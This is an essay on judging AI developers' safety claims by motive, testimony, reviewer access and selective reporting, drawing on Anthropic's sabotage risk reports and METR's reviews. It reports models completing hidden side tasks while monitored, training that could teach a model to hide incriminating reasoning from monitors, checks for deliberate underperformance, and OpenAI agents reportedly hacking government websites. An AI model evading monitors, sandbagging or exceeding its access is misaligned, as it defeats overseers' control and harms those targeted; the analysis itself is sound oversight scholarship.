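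The versions differ in how much reason they give to believe that M failed. The rival has no wish to flatter M, so its report is better evidence than the company's. The random program was just as likely to print the sentence if M had passed, so its output is not evidence. Someone who reads that output still gives M a (0.5 × 0.90) + (0.5 × 0.18) = 0.54 probability of failing, the same as before reading it, and the odds on M's inability are still even. If that reader then runs the tests and watches M fail, the odds rise to five to one, as they would for someone who had read the company's version.

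A reader who thinks the company's word is worthless is at even odds, like the random program's reader. The company's motive gives this reader no reason to think M is dangerous. It would do so only if the company were more likely to report a failure when M had passed than when M had failed. Self-interest doesn't imply that, since a company eager to release M would report a failure in both cases.

### The genetic fallacy and the ad hominem

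Judging whether a claim is true by its origin is called the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said in 1890 that the ring structure of benzene had come to him while he dozed and saw a snake seize its own tail. Some historians suspect he made the story up, but neither a dream nor an invented story about one is a reason to accept or reject a molecular structure. Chemists accepted the ring because it explained the number of different compounds benzene forms when other atoms replace its hydrogens.

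The philosopher Hans Reichenbach made this point more generally in *Experience and Prediction* (1938) by distinguishing how a thinker actually arrives at a result (the context of discovery) from how the thinker defends it to others (the context of justification). In his view, psychologists can study discovery, while the theory of knowledge studies justification and may replace the thinker's real train of thought with a more orderly one, which he called a rational reconstruction. A safety case is a rational reconstruction because its authors write it to show why a system is safe enough, not to record how the company came to want a release. Later philosophers doubted that the two contexts separate so cleanly. How someone obtained evidence can affect what it shows, for instance if they ran many tests and reported only the favourable ones.

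Companies most often hear a related charge, the circumstantial ad hominem. The term covers two different moves, but textbooks usually use it to mean an appeal to vested interest. Palomar College's *Ad Hominem* gives the example of someone who won't hear a munitions factory worker's case for a larger military budget. It adds that people are right to watch for conflicts of interest in law, journalism and business, and that judges must step aside from cases that touch their own interests. A ruling depends on the judge's own judgement, but an argument about military budgets need not depend on the judgement of the person making it.

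Walton (2010), in *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, describes an ad hominem argument that points to a clash between a person's words and deeds. A parent tells a child that smoking is unhealthy, and the child replies, "You smoke yourself." According to Walton, the child could reasonably question the parent's sincerity, but rejecting the argument outright would be a fallacy, since the parent may have good evidence that smoking causes lung disease. The parent might then explain that she has tried to stop and that nicotine is addictive, which would account for the inconsistency and, if anything, support her advice.

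Walton offers four questions for judging such a reply. Do the arguer's words and deeds really conflict? Can the arguer explain the conflict? Does the argument depend on the arguer's credibility? Does the critic conclude only that this credibility is open to question, or that the arguer's conclusion is false? The last two apply equally well to replies that cite vested interest. In M's case, the inference from inability to safety doesn't depend on the company's credibility, but the report that M failed the tests depends on it heavily if nobody outside the company can repeat them.

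Hitchcock, in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, goes further and denies that the fallacy exists. He defines a fallacy as a common mistake in reasoning that tends to deceive. He agrees that it would be a mistake to treat an allegation of bias as proof that a position is wrong, but he doesn't find people making it. In a 2005 presentation, the climate researcher Howard Barker showed a slide stating that almost all criticisms of global climate predictions had backers with much to lose from a change in policy. Hitchcock later asked him by email whether he meant this as a warning to scrutinise the critics' arguments carefully, and Barker replied, "Exactly!" But at the talk, Barker had told a questioner that the critics "are not motivated by a scientific interest in the truth", which an audience could easily take as more than advice to read carefully.

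### Origin as evidence

A critic can ask for more than scrutiny, because a claim's origin is often good evidence about whether it is true. A reader who learns that a temperature reading came from a broken thermometer commits no fallacy by ceasing to rely on it. A study's funding can matter in a similar way. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, by the health-research network Cochrane, reviewed papers that compared drug and device studies by their source of funding. Manufacturers' studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report favourable results on whether the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions. If funding predicts what a study reports, a reader may reasonably consider it when deciding how far to believe the study.

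This objection is correct, but it concedes less to the critic than it seems to. Let E be a premise, such as "M failed these tests", and C the conclusion. Then

P(C) = P(E) × P(C given E) + P(not-E) × P(C given not-E).

The author's motive can lower P(E), the probability that the premise is true, but it doesn't change P(C given E), the probability of the conclusion if the premise is true. A reader who distrusts the company should therefore be less sure that M failed, and has a reason to want someone else to run the tests.

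A harder objection is that motive can change the support itself, because "M failed these tests" leaves a great deal out. A company that wants M to fail can write weak prompts. A dangerous model might then fail 60% of the time instead of 18%, which would lower the likelihood ratio from 5 to 0.90 / 0.60 = 1.5 without anyone stating a falsehood. The weak prompts cause that drop, whatever the motive for writing them. An honest team using the same prompts would also get 1.5, and a greedy team that tested thoroughly would still get 5.

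If the document describes the prompts well enough, a reader can judge the ratio from them, and knowing the motive adds nothing. If it doesn't, the reader has to guess how hard the testers tried, and can reasonably take motive into account. Goemans and colleagues allowed for this when they listed commercial pressure on testers among the doubts about their cyber template. The guess concerns a separate premise, that the tests drew out everything M can do. Motive therefore affects whether to believe that premise, but not what would follow if it were true. This is still a large concession, because real documents leave out many such details.

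### Experiments on readers

*A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues, 2012) came close to testing how readers judge the same text when it is attributed to different authors. Of the 503 American specialists in internal medicine the researchers approached, 269 took part. Each physician read three abstracts describing imaginary trials of imaginary drugs for high blood lipids, diabetes and angina. The researchers randomly varied the trials' rigour between low, medium and high by changing features such as randomisation, blinding, sample size and length of follow-up. They also varied whether an abstract mentioned no funder, the US government's National Institutes of Health, or a large drug company. As NEJM Clinician notes, the drug-company version also disclosed the lead author's financial involvement, so the experiment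 can't separate the funder's effect from that of the author's own ties.

The physicians recognised good methods. Their odds of being more willing to prescribe a drug were about three times as high when the trial had high rigour as when it had medium rigour. Disclosing industry funding lowered their ratings. Compared with naming no funder, it reduced the odds of a better rating by 37% for the trial's rigour, 29% for confidence in its results and 32% for willingness to prescribe. Compared with NIH funding, it reduced the odds of greater willingness to prescribe by 48%. Kesselheim and colleagues found that the effects of funding were similar at all three levels of rigour.

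Later trials with other doctors did not find the same discount. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* tested 354 general practitioners and found no evidence of a large effect on their confidence, though it could reliably detect only a large one. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, a trial among Dutch psychiatrists, reported average credibility scores of 4.64 with a disclosure of industry funding and 4.76 without one, a difference of 0.12 (95% confidence interval −0.28 to 0.47). The psychiatrists reacted more to the study's outcome, rating abstracts with negative results 0.81 points more credible than those with positive results.

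Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, compared attacks on motive with attacks on evidence. The readers were 439 American college students in the first experiment and 199 adults from 39 states in the second. Each saw twelve unfamiliar or invented scientific claims, six alone and six followed by an attack. One claim, attributed to a Dr. Martinez, was that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. The attack might be that his study had no control group, or that the powder's maker had paid him as a consultant for over eight years. Readers rated how true they thought each claim was on a six-point scale. The table shows how far the average rating fell, compared with the same claims without an attack.

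| Attack | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a methodological flaw. | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| The scientist fabricated data in this study. | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| The scientist fabricated data in an earlier study. | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| The scientist had a financial conflict of interest. | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| The scientist's degree came from a university with low standards. | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Colleagues considered the scientist sloppy. | 0.15 | 0.12 |

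The first four attacks in the table did not differ significantly from one another in either experiment, although Barnes and colleagues had expected direct attacks on the evidence to do the most damage. The two attacks on competence had no significant effect.

### Whether the discounting was justified

Kesselheim and colleagues thought that the physicians in their study had given funding too much weight. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Clinical Research* (2012) quotes their view that a trial's rigour, "not its funding disclosure", should be a primary determinant of its credibility. *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a post on the blog of NEJM, which published the study, defended the physicians. It argued that neither an abstract nor an eight-page article can record every decision in a trial. In a large, randomised, blinded trial, a company can still compare its drug with a weak alternative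 or swap one outcome measure for another.

Cochrane's review supports the sceptics on this point. Industry studies did as well as others on most standard checks for bias and better on blinding, yet they favoured the sponsor more often. A physician who checked only those items would have missed whatever caused the difference. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting trials, accordingly treats the funder's exact role as context for judging rigour and the risk of bias.

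The right size for the discount is much less clear. If manufacturers' studies are 1.27 times as likely to be favourable, and the entire excess is bias, then 0.27 / 1.27, or about one in five of their favourable results, would not have been favourable under another sponsor. Some of the excess may have innocent causes, such as companies choosing more promising drugs to test. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* similarly concluded that some discount is rational if hidden problems are more common in industry-funded work, but that nobody could say precisely how much. The post also noted that three of the study's nine authors had received payments from drug companies or their trade association, but did not treat the study as less credible for that reason.

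The physicians' lower marks for rigour need a separate defence. They make sense as a guess about methods the abstract left out. But if the physicians marked down the randomisation and blinding that the abstract did describe, they made the mistake described in step 2.

Barnes's readers are harder to defend. They had little except Dr. Martinez's word, so they were right to take some account of his consulting fees. But a cancer study without a control group gives almost no support to its claim. By lowering their opinion as much for the fees as for the missing control group, readers treated a paid consultant's findings as almost worthless, which is far harsher than Cochrane's figures would justify. Or perhaps they didn't take the missing control group seriously enough. Either way, their reactions don't follow the evidence closely. Sloppiness barely changed their opinion, even though it makes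 a finding less likely to be true, and fraud in some other study changed it at least as much as fraud in the study behind the claim. Barnes and colleagues did not try to settle what ought to influence readers.

Yap argues in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony* that unconscious biases can make a personal attack seem effective even to people who recognise that it is irrelevant.

### Warnings as marketing

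Readers usually suspect a company's motives when it offers reassurance, but in 2026 critics of OpenAI and Anthropic were suspicious of the companies' warnings. Both companies were warning about AI systems that could design their own successors with little human involvement, and both had announced preliminary filings for stock-market listings in June. Daily Sabah reported that David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to obtain regulation that would sideline its competitors. It also reported that Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, had said the two companies' talk of a possible slowdown came across as "pre-IPO marketing".

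In September, the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* reported more proposed motives. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, argued that the companies were using safety to build a "moat" against smaller rivals. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of existential risk drew attention away from present dangers such as military AI. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to its recent pause in training its most advanced models.

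A company may well have motives to call its model dangerous, but if it sells access to the model, it also has an obvious motive to call it safe. If a motive were enough to refute a claim, then "this model is dangerous" and "this model is not dangerous" would both be false whenever the company said them. One of the two must be true, so a motive is not enough to refute a claim.

The charge of marketing is stronger as a reason for doubt than as a refutation. If a company would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning gives readers no evidence of the danger. But an uninformative warning is no reason to conclude that the danger is unreal, as President Trump did when he dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "hoax" designed to help China.

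Critics can also make the smoking child's reply to the companies, which warn of catastrophe while releasing new models every four to six weeks. Anthropic attributes this to competition, and has proposed a worldwide suspension of frontier development on condition that no competitor uses the pause to get ahead. Daily Sabah wrote that few expect anyone to meet that condition soon, so the explanation may be convenient as well as sincere. A critic could fairly use this to question how much Anthropic wants a pause, but it is very weak evidence about whether the systems are dangerous.

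Similar warnings came from people who had left these companies. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, resigned in September and called for a pause to keep "superhuman" systems from escaping their makers' control. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over similar concerns, thinks the companies' talk weakens the political will to do something useful. He now leads an AI safety advocacy organisation, so a determined critic could suggest a motive for him too.

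Other evidence for the warnings doesn't depend on anyone's sincerity. The evaluation lab Transluce revealed in September that OpenAI agents had hacked US and Australian government websites. A reader who suspects OpenAI of exaggerating for investors can examine the records of those intrusions and judge how far such incidents support a claim about danger to humanity.

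## Premises that rest on the developer's word

Readers of a safety case can seldom examine records like those of the OpenAI intrusions, because much of what a developer states concerns its own training runs, staff and computers, which outsiders cannot see. A premise is checkable if a reader can verify it without trusting the author, and testimonial if the reader has only the author's word for it. Some premises fall in between, because a reviewer with access to the company can check them for everyone else.

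Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on its model Claude Opus 4.6 contains premises of all these kinds. In it, Anthropic argues that the model is very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through its own actions, such as tampering with safety research. The table sorts eight of the premises by how a member of the public could accept them.

| Premise | How an outsider could come to accept it |
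|---|---|
| A strong case against each of eight routes to catastrophe gives high assurance overall. | Inspect the reasoning |
| The model is not fully reliable at tasks that take a human specialist hours. | Repeat the test |
| Told to complete a hidden side task while its thinking is monitored, the model succeeds 18% of the time. | Repeat the test |
| None of 16 staff thought the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. | Rely on a reviewer with access |
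| An automated scan gave no training environment more than 18 out of 100 for encouraging power-seeking. | Rely on a reviewer with access |
| No scenario from the alignment tests went into the model's training. | Take the company's word |
| Automatic monitoring covers at least 10% of prompts by most staff who use Claude Code, the company's coding tool. | Take the company's word |
| Limits on outgoing data make it harder to copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) unnoticed. | Take the company's word |

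Anyone can test the first premise by trying to think of a ninth route. Customers can run Opus 4.6 on long tasks, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has done so, but repeating the hidden-task test would also require the same tasks and settings. Only Anthropic holds the survey answers and scan results, though METR has seen part of that material. For the last three premises, the public has little beyond Anthropic's statement. METR recommended raising the monitoring coverage towards 100%, but did not describe checking the 10% figure.

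A single premise can combine several kinds. Anthropic printed the instructions for its scan, so any reader can judge whether the scan looked for the right thing, but not whether the scores are accurate. The company could make a premise that rests on its word easier to check, for example by letting a reviewer search the training data for test scenarios.

### How much a report is worth

Suppose a company reports that its model passed a safety test that no outsider can repeat. Before the report, a reader gives the model a 0.7 probability of having passed. The company always reports a pass if there was one, and falsely reports a pass with probability f if there was not. By Bayes' rule,

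P(passed given report) = 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3f).

| Chance of a false report if the model did not pass (f) | Likelihood ratio (1/f) | Probability that the model passed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50 | 0.99 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.70 |

Motive matters here because it affects f. A reader should usually set f higher for a company that gains from a pass than for a tester with nothing at stake. Someone who watches the test doesn't need to estimate f.

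At f = 1 the report leaves the reader at their initial 0.7. As with the report that M failed its tests, a reader who goes below that is assuming that the company is more likely to make the report when it is false than when it is true.

It is sometimes reasonable to be suspicious when a company says it passed a test but doesn't publish enough for others to check. Suppose a company that passed would issue such a bare statement 40% of the time, while a company hiding a bad result would always issue one. The bare statement then lowers the probability of a pass from 0.70 to 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.30), or about 0.48. This reasoning works only if the company had little reason not to publish more. If the details would help someone build a weapon, an honest company would also withhold them, and the bare statement is no longer suspicious.

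A false report can also be an honest mistake, so f should be above zero even for a company the reader considers scrupulous. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes such a case, which Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that should have stopped its models from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors give feedback on the models. About 50,000 people had access. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the logging, so flagged conversations never reached a reviewer.

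Anthropic had published a Risk Report in February, while the gap was open, without considering these platforms as a source of risk. It later searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse, but raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". It also concluded that other gaps of this kind were now more likely to exist. An honest company that did not know about the gap would have published the same reassurance.

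### Theories of testimony

Philosophers disagree about whether a reader needs evidence of a source's reliability before believing the source. David Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), held that people are justified in trusting witnesses only because experience has shown that reports usually match the facts. This view is called reductionist because it reduces trust in testimony to ordinary evidence from observation. Thomas Reid gave the classic anti-reductionist answer in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764). He argued that people are naturally inclined both to tell the truth and to believe others, and that children could learn almost nothing if they had to check their teachers first. On this view, a reader may believe a source unless there is good reason for doubt.

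The two views differ less over safety cases than over ordinary conversation, because the company's stake in the outcome is a good reason for doubt. Even an anti-reductionist therefore needs evidence about the company before believing it. The disagreement matters more for a reviewer with no obvious stake. A follower of Reid could believe the reviewer straight away, while a follower of Hume would first want to know how earlier reviews had turned out.

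In *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann assume that the reader is unsure whether a source is reliable and can learn about its reliability from the report itself. In their basic model, a reliable source reports the truth, while an unreliable one gives answers unrelated to the truth. If an unreliable company would always report a pass, then f is the probability that the company is unreliable, so a reader who sets f at 0.3 is 70% sure that the company is reliable.

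When that company reports a pass, the reader becomes more confident that the model passed but less confident that the company is reliable. A reliable company would report a pass only when the model passes, which is 70% of the time, while an unreliable one would always report a pass. The report therefore lowers the probability that the company is reliable from 0.70 to 0.49 / 0.79, or 0.62, and raises the probability that the model passed from 0.70 to 0.89.

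Disclosing bad news, by contrast, can raise trust in a company. Suppose an unreliable company would admit to a failed test 10% of the time and a reliable one 30% of the time. An admission then raises the probability that the company is reliable from 0.70 to 0.21 / 0.24, or about 0.88. Anthropic's account of its missing filters is an admission of this sort. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the August report moderately reassuring for a similar reason. He had expected mistakes at least as bad but had not expected the company to disclose them all. His reassurance depended on Anthropic not having left out the worst, and the model doesn't account for a company that admits small failures so that readers won't suspect it of hiding a large one.

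### What a false statement costs

Legal penalties and the risk of exposure can lower f by giving a developer more to lose from lying. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading" statement about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

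The prohibition does not cover statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. It therefore does little about honest mistakes, although a company that never checked an important claim may struggle to show that making it was reasonable.

The European Union's AI Act provides for much larger fines, but for statements made to the regulator. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model for giving the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A false sentence in a published risk report doesn't by itself lead to this fine.

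Whether a fine deters a false statement depends on the chance of detection as well as the size of the fine. Suppose a false statement would earn a company $100 million by allowing an earlier release, and there is a 10% chance that the authorities discover it. A single maximum fine in California is $1 million, so the expected fine is $100,000. A company with a turnover of $20 billion that made the same statement to the Commission could be fined $600 million, so the expected fine is $60 million. The lie is still profitable in both cases. If the chance of discovery rises to 30%, the expected European fine is $180 million and the lie is no longer profitable, but one California fine would be smaller than the gain even if discovery were certain. Lost customers and lawsuits from investors would add to the cost in both places.

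A developer's employees are the most likely to know that one of its statements is false. SB 53 prohibits retaliation against staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation of the act to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. This protection doesn't cover every employee who might notice a false premise. The act also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Anthropic lists an anonymous channel for reporting possible violations of its own safety commitments. An internal channel is useful only if the people who receive the reports act on them.

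If penalties and possible whistleblowers reduced f from 0.3 to 0.1, a reported pass would raise the reader's confidence to 0.96 instead of 0.89. More of the remaining doubt would then be about mistakes, which someone has to look for.

### What a reviewer with access can check

METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage reports for mistakes and misstatements, in 2025 for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and in 2026 for Opus 4.6. For both reviews, METR received the unredacted report and a draft of Anthropic's internal critique, and could ask the company questions.

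METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that METR began with an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that it asked Anthropic to confirm or deny. One was that nobody had observed the model underperforming on purpose at any point in training. Another was that Anthropic had shared everything it knew that was essential to judging the model's dangerous abilities. METR asked Anthropic to let its employees see the answers, which gave anyone who knew an answer was wrong a chance to object. METR also asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the report. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of violations of its safety policy related to sabotage risks.

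METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. That condition matters because an employee who merely repeats the company's answer adds no evidence, which leaves the reader's confidence at 0.89 in the model of the reported pass. If the employee's account is instead independent of the company's and has the same f of 0.3, both will be false only 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time when the AI model did not pass. Two matching reports would raise the reader's confidence to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.09), or 0.96. By the time METR published, it had managed only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies.

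In one checklist answer, Anthropic wrote that its training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Such pressure could teach a model to leave incriminating thoughts out of the text that monitors read. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

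The staff survey on Opus 4.6 needed a similar correction. Five of the 16 participants initially gave answers that implied higher capability. Three thought a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher was likely within three months, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted all five and later wrote in its February Risk Report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that one of the five never directly answered the question again, while the other 15 participants put the chance below 50%. In its original review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one.

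METR also worried that employees might feel pressure to give a more reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It found no reason to think they had been strongly pressured, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. METR was able to correct the count because it had access, but the account of how five people came to change or clarify their views still came from Anthropic.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) reports that when METR asked about the 18% figure for hidden side tasks, Anthropic privately disclosed that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability to hide what it was doing, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected faults. As in Bovens and Hartmann's model, the disclosure made the reassuring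 conclusion more credible but reduced the credibility of its source.

Other private information counted against Anthropic's case. The company had argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to its predecessor, Opus 4.5, that the older model's good record was reassuring. After learning how the scale and training had changed, METR thought the models might differ too much for that argument to hold. But other details reassured METR. Anthropic had reported publicly that the scan of training environments failed on a small minority of them. METR learned that this was 4%, and that Anthropic's staff had done a basic check of those environments by hand, which removed much of METR's concern.

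### Redactions

The public version of a report may omit a passage that the argument needs, even when a reviewer has seen the full version. Anthropic (2025) said it removed text from its first sabotage report because some passages could help people misuse its models and others would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough benefit to the public. Readers of the public version cannot check whether those reasons apply.

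METR judged the redactions in both sabotage reports by four criteria:

- Scope: the general nature and extent of what the company removed.
- Justification: whether METR agrees with the reasons the company states in public.
- Balance: whether the redactions are a reasonable compromise between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
- Materiality: whether any of the hidden text matters to METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

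The Opus 4.6 report had five redactions. Anthropic said four were to protect intellectual property, but METR found that one of these contained only commercially sensitive information, not intellectual property. Anthropic labeled the fifth "public safety", which METR would have extended to "operational security". METR thought that revealing any of the five passages would do Anthropic some harm without much improving the public's understanding of the risk, but that some information from one of them could have been published with little harm. The redacted text did not greatly influence METR's conclusions.

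A justified redaction can still hide a premise that the safety case needs, so materiality matters most to a reader who has only the public text. In 2025, Anthropic redacted its estimates of how much more effective compute had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model. Effective compute is the computing power that a fixed set of training methods would have needed to reach the same performance. The estimates helped to rule out a dramatic jump in ability, and METR counted them among the only redactions material to its own assessment. METR agreed that they should stay secret, and at its suggestion Anthropic told the public that it had shared them with METR. METR could not directly verify the estimates, so the public relies on METR's judgment that they support the argument, and both rely on Anthropic for their accuracy.

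SB 53 allows a developer to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security by removing text from the documents the act requires. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the original for five years, so an investigator could later compare the two versions.

### Trusting the reviewer

Public readers of these reviews have to trust METR, which worked under conditions that Anthropic partly controlled. Anthropic checked both sabotage reviews before publication under a nondisclosure agreement, and in 2026 it could also veto publication. In return, METR could say publicly throughout that it was doing a review, so a veto would have been noticeable. METR could also state whether Anthropic had removed anything. During the check on the Opus 4.6 review, METR reworded one minor point to reveal less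 about the training changes since Opus 4.5.

Anthropic let METR publish its finding that the evidence in the February Risk Report's section on automated research was inadequate, which is some evidence that the veto did not prevent criticism. METR wants future checks to cover only sensitive information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says METR had more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in its earlier engagements.

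A reviewer can also have its own reasons to be lenient. If it needs a company's permission to examine the next model, it may hesitate to embarrass the company over this one, even if the company isn't paying it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, includes a plan for external review by at least one party that is expert, experienced, credible, candid and "disinterested". Anthropic says that since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees appoint members of Anthropic's board, has been able to request such a review and approve the reviewer. This limits the company's power to pick a friendly reviewer, provided that the trustees use their authority and are independent of management.

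Even a fully independent review supports only the claims it examined. METR's review of the February Risk Report covered automated research but not the sections on chemical and biological weapons, the area where the filters were later found to be missing.

The trust did not request an external review of the August report. Instead, Anthropic gave its own model, Mythos 5, access to internal messages, documents and code, and published the model's assessment. The Next Web reports that the model spent 24 minutes on the task and began by pointing out that it was a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models. It called the section on misalignment largely faithful, but criticised Anthropic for completely redacting an incident that it described as among the most informative about the models' alignment. It wrote that Anthropic could have published a version without the sensitive details. Anthropic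 called the criticisms fair. Readers still do not know what the incident was, and the only published judgement of its importance comes from Anthropic's own model.

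## Premises chosen by an interested author

Readers could at least see from Anthropic's redaction that something was missing from its August report. An author can also omit a finding without saying so, and checking the stated premises won't reveal the omission. Suppose a company runs ten safety tests on a model, the model passes three, and the company reports only those three. An auditor who repeats them may well see the model pass again. Every stated premise is true and checkable, but a reader who doesn't know about the seven failures will think the model is much safer than it is.

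This is selective reporting, which means choosing which true findings to state after seeing how they came out. *Filtered Evidence*, an entry on the reasoning and AI forum LessWrong, calls the result "filtered evidence", meaning evidence that someone selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis.

### The requirement of total evidence

In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap held that people deciding how far to believe a hypothesis must take account of all the relevant evidence they have. He called this the requirement of total evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, he treated it as part of the methodology of induction, not of inductive logic itself. For Carnap, a chosen system of inductive logic fixes the probability of a hypothesis H given evidence E, whatever else anyone knows. But that probability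 is a fair rate for betting on H only if E is all the relevant evidence the bettor has.

Two people could agree exactly on how strongly three passed tests support the claim that a model is safe, and still reasonably differ in how confident they are that it is safe, because one of them also knows about seven failed ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* (2006) gives an everyday example. A man says that his name is Fritz, which is normally a good reason to believe it, but a listener who then learns that he is a pathological liar no longer has that reason. This kind of new information is called an undercutting defeater.

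The reader of a safety case doesn't know about the seven failures, so the requirement to use total evidence doesn't cover them. But the reader does know that a company with a stake in the outcome decided what to include, and that fact is part of the total evidence. Taken alone, three passes support the claim of safety equally whoever reports them, but a reader always has this other evidence as well.

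The requirement of total evidence is central to Bayesian theories of knowledge, though Peter Fisher Epstein has argued that it gives wrong answers in several examples. In *The Requirement of Total Evidence*, Barrett and Sober (2020) examine the example they find most interesting and argue that Epstein analysed it wrongly.

### The clever arguer

In *The Bottom Line*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines an auction of two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Various signs hint at which one, but none is perfectly reliable. For example, a blue stamp is more common on boxes with diamonds. A "clever arguer" sells his services to the higher bidder, the owner of box B. He writes at the bottom of a page that box B contains the diamond, then fills the space above with every sign in favour of B and none in favour of A.

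In Yudkowsky's example, the arguer fixed the sentence at the bottom before considering any of the signs, so it is evidence of which owner paid the arguer more. It is evidence about where the diamond is only if owners with diamonds tend to bid differently from owners without them, and nothing the arguer adds above it can change that. A curious inquirer would instead list all the signs on both boxes and then write down a probability that depends on them, such as 85% for box B.

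Safety cases are open to this criticism because their authors begin with a top claim and look for premises to support it. *Against the Bottom Line*, a reply to Yudkowsky, denies that there is anything wrong with writing the conclusion first. On its account, people usually reach a conclusion by intuition, look for reasoning that supports it, and then check the reasoning and discard what fails. Bias does its damage when people stop checking too early because they like the result. dkl9 (2023), in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, adds that a convincing argument is usually harder to make for a false claim than for a true one, so even a hired arguer's success is some evidence for the claim. The strength of that evidence depends on how hard the audience is to convince.

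Unlike the conclusion, the signs are evidence no matter who points them out. If box B really has a blue stamp, it is more likely to contain the diamond. But an arguer with enough signs to choose from could lead a listener to either conclusion without lying. Yudkowsky took up this problem a day later in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, where he argues that "the arguer said the box has a blue stamp" is a different piece of evidence from "the box has a blue stamp". A listener who can't see the box has to compare how likely this arguer, given how they choose what to mention, would be to say those words if the diamond were in B and if it were in A.

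He illustrates this with the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks door 1 of three, one of which hides $100,000, and the host opens door 2 to show an empty room. The contestant sees the same empty room whichever rule the host follows, but the odds depend on the rule. If the host always opens an empty room that the contestant didn't pick, switching to door 3 wins two times in three. If the host always opens door 2, whatever is behind it, doors 1 and 3 are equally likely to hide the money. If the host opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the money, switching always loses.

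Yudkowsky also warns against dismissing every unwelcome argument because someone filtered its evidence. People who already know the evidence on both sides have no reason to infer from a one-sided argument that more is hidden, and they still have to deal with the facts it cites. People hearing about a subject for the first time, and from one side only, should be wary. Most of the public is in that position with a developer's internal tests.

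He notes that courts deal with the problem by hearing two biased sides, on the theory that one or the other will want to present each piece of evidence. He thinks two clever arguers are almost as good as one curious inquirer if there are only two boxes. Critics of a safety case can act as the other side, but only if they can see the evidence the company left out.

### Ten tests and three reported passes

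The ten-test example shows how much difference the reporting rule can make. Suppose a safe model passes each test with probability 0.9 and an unsafe model passes each with probability 0.5, independently of the others. The company truthfully reports three passes and doesn't mention the other seven tests. The last column of the table is for a reader who began at even odds that the model was safe.

| How the company chose its report | Chance of the report if the model is safe | Chance if it is unsafe | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the model is safe |
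|---|---|---|---|---|
| It fixed on these three tests before running any. | 0.9³ = 0.729 | 0.5³ = 0.125 | 5.8 | 0.85 |
| It ran all ten and then picked three passes. | 1.000 | 0.945 | 1.06 | 0.51 |
| It reports every pass, so the model failed the other seven tests. | 0.9³ × 0.1⁷ | 0.5³ × 0.5⁷ | 0.00007 | 0.00007 |

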